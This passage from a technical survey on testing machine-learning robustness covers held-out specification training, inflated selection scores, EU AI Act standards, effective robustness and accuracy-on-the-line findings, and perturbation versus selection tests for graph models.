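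Mixing ordinary data into the second stage largely prevented this, and accuracy on ordinary passage questions was then 83.4%. The next table gives results for the mixed version. Each score combines the suite's average pass rate $s_T$ with performance on ordinary data $s_{iid}$ as a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

$$G = \frac{2\,s_T\,s_{iid}}{s_T+s_{iid}}$$

| Task | No training on the suite | Every ability in training | Tested ability held out | Its whole category held out |
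|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Answers from a passage | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

With the category held out, scores rise by 7.5 points for film reviews and about one point for duplicate questions, and fall by four points for the passage task. A developer who looked only at the third column would report gains of about 20 points on every task.

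Holding out a single ability can also make a model look worse than it is. "Is Ann married to Bo?" and "Is Bo married to Ann?" are duplicate questions, but "Is Ann taller than Bo?" and "Is Bo taller than Ann?" are not. A model trained on only one of these patterns tends to wrongly apply its label to the other. A model trained on neither doesn't learn this false rule.

Later models made it possible to state the wanted behaviour in the prompt instead of training on it. Luz de Araujo and Roth wrote instructions such as "typos in the question are irrelevant to the answer" and gave them to seven models, the most capable being a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Models with fewer than three billion parameters mostly did worse with the instructions, and larger ones generally did slightly better. ChatGPT's combined score on duplicate questions rose from 77.3 to 80.1 with all the instructions, and to 78.0 without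 the instruction for the ability under test. Both the gain and the gap between covered and uncovered abilities were therefore much smaller than after training. Leaving out the relevant instruction usually made little difference, so the improvement seems to come from the instructions as a whole.

### The same precaution for a selected split

To optimise a model directly for a selection test, developers add samples of the tested kind, such as large graphs, to the training set. The model may well improve, but the test no longer measures its performance on unfamiliar graph sizes.

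A developer can weaken the test without training on any large graphs. Suppose they try 20 settings, all with a true accuracy of 76%, and keep the one that scores best on the 112 large graphs of PROTEINS. Each score has a standard error of about four points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 83% on average, seven points higher by luck alone. Different settings of one network tend to fail on the same graphs, so the real effect would be smaller, but it would still inflate the score.

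Developers can avoid this by choosing the settings on other data. If a collection of graphs is sorted by size, a developer could train on the smallest 50%, choose settings on those between the 50th and 70th percentiles, and run the final model once on the largest 10%. Results on the middle group give some warning if the model does worse on larger graphs, while the largest graphs are kept for the final test.

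Luz de Araujo and Roth note that their method of holding out groups suits any data with meaningful groups. It works well for hospitals and molecular scaffolds, because a tester can leave out each in turn. It works less well for graph sizes, because a model trained on small and large graphs but not medium ones has examples on both sides of the gap. Only leaving out the largest graphs tests whether the model can handle graphs larger than those it trained on. To test whether a training method works in general, a developer can choose its settings on one dataset and keep them when trying it on others, as Buffelli's team did.

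### How often researchers check

In the survey by Roth and colleagues, 62 of the 74 influential papers from 2018 to mid-2023 tried to improve a specification as well as measure it. Twenty-six used only direct methods, 27 used only indirect ones, and nine used both.

The checks for side effects were uneven. Six of the 62 papers did not report the task metric. According to the survey's table, one of the six is Buffelli's paper on larger graphs, so the survey found no measure there of how the method affected accuracy at ordinary sizes. Papers could also check for side effects by reporting a second specification or by looking closely at task performance, for instance in different groups of samples. Of all 74 papers, 42 did only the first, four did only the second, two did both, and 26 did neither.

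Reporting a second specification may add little protection if it is similar to the first. For example, a model that has adapted to one adversarial attack will often withstand another with the same budget, even though the two attacks count as separate specifications. Holding out a category, as in the experiments with BERT, is a much more demanding test.

The papers also gave little help in using the tests. Of the 74, 59 gave no advice on what part a specification should play in development. Most of the advice in the other 15 was vague or left the decision to experts, and Roth and colleagues found only one concrete recommendation, in a study of models that predict heart disease. The study advised against adding a fairness penalty during training and recommended instead choosing models whose predicted risks match the actual rates in every group of patients, and then setting the threshold for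 treatment.

### Where the law relies on technical standards

Most researchers can ignore a specification they consider poor, but a company has less freedom if the specification is part of a legal standard. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust, but does not give a test or a pass mark. The European Commission asks standards organisations to work out the details. Once it has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still rebut that presumption with evidence. If the standards organisations fail to produce a standard, the Commission can adopt common specifications of its own.

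Roth and colleagues point out that this arrangement assumes that every requirement has a metric that measures it accurately, and that changing a system to meet a specification does not harm its overall performance. Bunzel's figures are evidence against the second assumption, at least for image classifiers under adversarial training. Article 15's own requirements can therefore conflict, since a provider who raises robustness in this way may lower accuracy.

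A standard specifies what to measure and leaves the training method to the provider. If it named one public set of altered images, the easiest way to comply could be to train on images made the same way. A standards body could discourage this by requiring ordinary accuracy as well as a robustness score, and by having assessors use some alterations unknown to the provider in advance. Roth and colleagues make a related recommendation to hold out some evaluation metrics from development.

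In 2024, policymakers had not agreed on how to define or measure robustness, or where to set the threshold. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

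## What perturbation and selection tests predict about behaviour in use

People who rely on a robustness score want to know how a system will do on data nobody has collected yet. Researchers can only approximate such data, usually with natural distribution shifts, which are sets of unaltered inputs from another time, place or source. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, some with altered images and some with new photographs. Robustness to the altered images was mostly a poor predictor of robustness to the new photographs.

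### Separating robustness from accuracy

A more accurate model usually does better on every test, so a high score on new photographs doesn't show that the model is robust. Suppose model P is 80% accurate on ordinary test photographs and 75% on a new set, while model Q is 90% accurate on the ordinary photographs and 76% on the new set. Q does slightly better on the new set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for P.

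Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. They take models with no special robustness training and fit a line β that predicts accuracy on the new set from ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that line:

$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta(acc_1(f))$$

Here $acc_1$ is ordinary accuracy and $acc_2$ is accuracy on the new set. Before fitting the line, they convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, an improvement from 98% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to 67%.

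For example, the fitted line might be logit β(x) = 0.9 logit(x) − 0.5.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy x | 80% | 90% |
| logit(x) | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| 0.9 logit(x) − 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| Expected accuracy β(x) | 67.9% | 81.4% |
| Actual accuracy on the new set | 75% | 76% |
| Effective robustness | +7.1 points | −5.4 points |

Positive effective robustness doesn't make P the better choice. If a developer had produced P by applying a robustness method to Q, the method would have lowered accuracy on the new set from 76% to 75%. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy relative robustness, and they count a method as useful only if its effective and relative robustness are both positive.

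### Altered images against new photographs

Of the models, 78 had standard training, 86 had a treatment meant to make them robust, and 30 had much more training data than ImageNet provides. The altered images included PGD attacks with small budgets and corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. The table excludes the standard models and gives correlations between effective robustness on altered images and on unaltered ones.

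| Unaltered test images | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, collected in the same way as ImageNet | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet, objects in a variety of scenes | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Single frames from two video collections | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| The worst of about 20 neighbouring frames, same videos | 0.65 and 0.52 | 0.84 and 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | 0.02 | −0.12 |

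The high correlations for neighbouring video frames make sense because such frames differ only slightly, as an image and its adversarial copy do. Yet on the worst frames, adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary network in one collection and 0.7 points less in the other.

Three versions of ResNet-50 show how little the gains on altered images carried over to ImageNetV2.

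| Training | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Attacked images | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 41.6% | 21.2% | −0.8 points |
| On heavily distorted images (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 75.8% | 58.3% | 33.7% | −0.1 points |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | 62.4% | 32.4% | about 60% | +0.5 points |

Training on distorted images raised accuracy on corrupted images by nearly 17 points, but it raised effective robustness, which is accuracy on a new test beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, by less than one point. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural tests, and it didn't always work. The most accurate model lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, when its ordinary accuracy predicted a loss of 8.6. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points.

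The weak correlation for ImageNetV2 may come partly from the narrow range of effective robustness on that set, which was only about −1.4 to 2.1 points, and from sampling error, which is up to half a point for a score on its 10,000 photographs. The results for individual corruptions are harder to dismiss. Robustness to changes in brightness correlated with robustness on ImageNetV2 at up to 0.56, yet training on such changes produced no substantial gain on ImageNetV2. Similarly, a network trained on changes of colour saturation lost 1% under those changes, while an ordinary network lost 12%, but on neighbouring video frames they lost 18% and 19% respectively. A correlation between two tests therefore does not guarantee that training for one will improve the other.

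### Where altered images did predict

Tests on altered images were better at predicting robustness on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Among models with robustness treatments other than adversarial training, robustness to corruptions correlated with robustness on ImageNet-R at 0.76. A larger network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, although the same training gave almost none on ImageNetV2. The benefit may have carried over to ImageNet-R because heavy distortion changes texture, as a painting does.

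In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) answer yes for models that label every pixel of a street scene. They trained the models on the Cityscapes dataset, tested them on copies of its images altered by 15 programmed corruptions, and compared the scores with results on photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night. The average score on the altered images had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on those photographs.

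The match varied much more for particular conditions. Programmed snow predicted performance in real snow well (a correlation of 0.87), but programmed fog predicted performance in real fog poorly (0.35), less well than programmed frost did (0.68). Performance under the brightness corruption had a correlation of only 0.27 with performance in real night scenes, probably because that corruption makes images lighter. A tester should therefore check each corruption against real data before assuming that it represents the condition it is named after.

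Agnihotri and colleagues did not control for ordinary accuracy, which alone could produce much of the overall correlation. If ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.9 with scores on corrupted images and 0.85 with scores in real bad weather, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77 with no other link between them. The result is still useful for choosing the finished model that performs best in bad weather, whatever the reason, but it is weaker evidence for a developer who wants to know whether a robustness method works.

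Some direct evidence suggests that training on synthetic changes can help. *CNS-Bench* (2025) trained a ResNet-50 further on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and synthetic shifted images, and its accuracy on a real shifted dataset improved without a significant loss on ImageNet.

### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness relies on a regular relation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues examined how widely this relation holds in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), using more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on ordinary data, on a scale similar to the logit. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy on shifted data that a straight line accounts for.

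| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A second collection of similar photographs | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with programmed fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Older satellite images | Newer ones, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 0.536 |

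On CIFAR-10, models stayed close to the same line relating accuracy on ordinary data to accuracy on shifted data when their size, length of training or number of training images changed. Where such a line holds, the most accurate model on ordinary data is usually also the most accurate on shifted data, so a tester can choose between models without testing them on shifted data. The tester still needs that test to measure how far accuracy drops, since it can be much lower on shifted data.

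*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows how to estimate that drop without labels for the shifted data. It measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on ordinary data and on shifted data. If these two rates lie along a line when plotted against each other, accuracy tends to lie along nearly the same line, so the tester can use it to estimate accuracy on the shifted data. This would save much of the labelling work in a selection test when the selected data have no labels yet.

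### Where the line breaks

The tissue images in WILDS are an exception. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new one, so accuracy on familiar hospitals was almost useless for choosing a model. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 also broke the pattern, but adding fog did not.

Shortcuts in the training data can bend or reverse the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the colour of a handwritten digit often gave away its label in training but was less reliable in the test. When some training labels were also wrong and the models fitted every label, including the wrong ones, models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on the shifted test. Stopping training early restored the usual pattern. *Accuracy on the Curve*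 (2023) found that shortcuts bend the line into a crescent, and that agreement between models then lies above accuracy, so accuracy estimates made from agreement, without labels, would tend to be too high. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data fail when subgroups involve a strong shortcut, but not when the subgroups are different classes of object.

An average over a whole test set can hide such a reversal. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from a different hospital system. Ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the new images. The researchers then searched for a subset of these images with the opposite relation and found one of 55,000,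 77% of the total, where the correlation was −0.60.

Both results can be true. If each extra point of ordinary accuracy comes with a 0.2-point drop on 77% of the images and a three-point gain on the rest, accuracy on the whole set still rises by about half a point. In the X-ray data, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged space between the lungs.

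The search was designed to find a negative correlation, so the subset's size doesn't estimate how often shortcuts do harm. But Salaudeen and colleagues measured the final correlations on models not used in the search, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Wrong labels could account for some of the effect. In a yes-or-no task, a model is scored as correct on a wrongly labelled image only if it misclassifies the image, so better models score lower on such images. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation on the grounds that the correlation was near zero for the images that models most often misclassified. This is only partial evidence, because accuracy can't vary much on images that nearly every model gets wrong.

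*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* finds that most leading tests of this kind still show accuracy on the line, and argues that they therefore don't test whether a model relies on harmful shortcuts. To test for this reliance, a tester has to select data in which the shortcut leads to wrong answers, such as photographs of blond men for a model that associates blond hair with women.

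### Models that combine images and text

All the models in Taori's study were ImageNet classifiers. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models that learn from images paired with text, including versions of CLIP with extra adversarial training. These robust versions were 34.2% accurate on ImageNet-A and 31.6% accurate on photographs of objects with a misleading written label attached. Standard CLIP did better on both, though its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was comparable. The comparison was between three standard OpenAI models and six robust ones, so the choice of models may explain part of the gap. Still, the result agrees with the earlier finding that robustness to attack doesn't make models robust to difficult real photographs.

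The newer SigLIP2 models did best on nearly all the difficult images, without adversarial training. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied or better-targeted training data may explain this, an explanation that would also fit Taori's results.

Corruption tests remain difficult for some multimodal models. Li and colleagues found that Gemini and GPT-4o had significant difficulty with the unfamiliar distortions in LAION-C. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that models with more parameters are not always more robust to corruption. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) tests nine training methods under the same rules on changes of data source, corrupted inputs and missing inputs, such as a video without its sound. Earlier comparisons of these methods had not tested corrupted or missing inputs.

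### The two kinds of test side by side

| | Perturbation-based test | Selection-based test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the correct label | The original input, provided the alteration preserves it | The dataset, including any errors in it |
| Dependence on the model tested | Strong for adversarial searches, none for fixed alterations | None, unless a model's errors decide what goes in |
| Realism | Ranges from typing errors to patterns only an attacker would make | Real inputs, though the mix may be unusual |
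| Control over what varies | High | Low, since other properties change too |
| Coverage | Any sample at any strength, but only changes that somebody can specify | Changes that nobody can specify, but only as many as the data contain |
| Cost | Computation, and people to check labels | Cheap if the data record the attribute, otherwise expensive |
| Need for retraining | None | Often, to keep the selected kind of data out of training |

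Control matters most when a model fails and a developer wants to know why. A program that adds fog to a photograph leaves the objects where they were. ImageNet-R changes the style of its images, but *CNS-Bench* notes that it also changes shapes and viewpoints, so a failure on ImageNet-R could have several causes. A program can also apply a single change at different strengths. When *CNS-Bench* applied seven levels of contrast to ImageNet photographs, the ranking of models changed with the level, which an average score would have hidden.

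Selection gives better coverage than perturbation when the important change is hard to describe. Tissue slides from two hospitals already contain the differences between them, so nobody had to write a program to produce those differences. But if the collection has few slides from a third hospital, the tester cannot make more. The work needed for a selection test also depends on what records were kept. Sorting graphs by size takes almost no work, while finding every photograph with a partly hidden object may require people to look at all of them.

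### Testing graph size both ways

Guo and colleagues applied perturbation and selection tests to methods for learning from graphs. The general-purpose model OFA lost 12.0 points of accuracy when they added strong noise to the node features and 5.9 points when they deleted half the edges, while many ordinary GNNs stayed fairly stable. But OFA scored highest of all the methods on unfamiliar molecular scaffolds in BACE. The noise tests used networks of papers and web pages rather than molecules, so the difference could come from the data. A cleaner comparison applies both kinds of test to the same property in the same task.

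The eight-graph dataset, where the task is to detect loops, allows selection and enlargement tests with graphs of the same sizes. The selection test uses the ring of nine and the chain of ten. An enlargement test can match their sizes by adding five nodes to each of the held-out graphs, the ring of four and the star. The tester can attach the new nodes as a tail or insert them into existing edges. Inserting them turns the ring of four into a ring of nine and lengthens the arms of the star. Neither method creates or breaks a loop, so the labels stay correct.

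| The model reports a loop when | Tail attached | Edges lengthened | Large graphs selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node has at least two neighbours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| There is a ring of five nodes or fewer | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| There are at least as many edges as nodes, and no more than eight nodes | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| There are at least as many edges as nodes | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

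All four models are right on the training graphs and the original held-out graphs. Only the third has a fault that depends on the total number of nodes. A tester who can't see the models' rules could discover this by adding one node at a time. The first model fails as soon as the ring has a tail of one node, and the second fails when the ring reaches six nodes. The third fails at nine nodes, however the tester adds them.

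Real molecules are harder to enlarge because attaching atoms to a molecule in NCI1 makes a different compound, and only a laboratory could determine whether that compound acts against cancer cells. One rule avoids this by placing separate copies of a molecule in one graph. The compound stays the same, so its label should still hold. Three copies of a 20-atom molecule make a graph of 60 atoms, close to the average of 61 for the large graphs in NCI1.

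Copying changes the number of nodes and almost nothing else. Every atom keeps its neighbours, every ring keeps its length, and the class proportions stay the same. The tester can also compare each enlarged graph with its original. In a message-passing network, the final numbers at the nodes don't change, so only the pooling step can cause a new error. A sum over the nodes triples, while an average stays the same. A network that averages therefore passes the test automatically, regardless of how it would perform on a real molecule of 60 atoms.

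The selected molecules are real, but they differ from the small ones in structure and class proportions, and they have no small originals for comparison. Running both tests narrows down the possible causes.

| Accuracy on copies | Accuracy on selected large graphs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Size alone can cause errors, and may explain some of the fall on real large graphs |
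| Holds | Falls | New structure, different class proportions or harder graphs |
| Falls | Holds | Real large graphs don't trigger the fault, or a change in class proportions hides it |
| Holds | Holds | No sign of a problem at these sizes, though other large graphs may still cause one |

If accuracy falls on both the copies and the real large molecules, the tester can retrain the network with averaging instead of summing, which removes the errors on the copies. If accuracy recovers similarly on the real large molecules, that suggests sums that grow with molecule size caused much of the drop. If it stays low, the tester would next compare the structure and class proportions of the small and large molecules.
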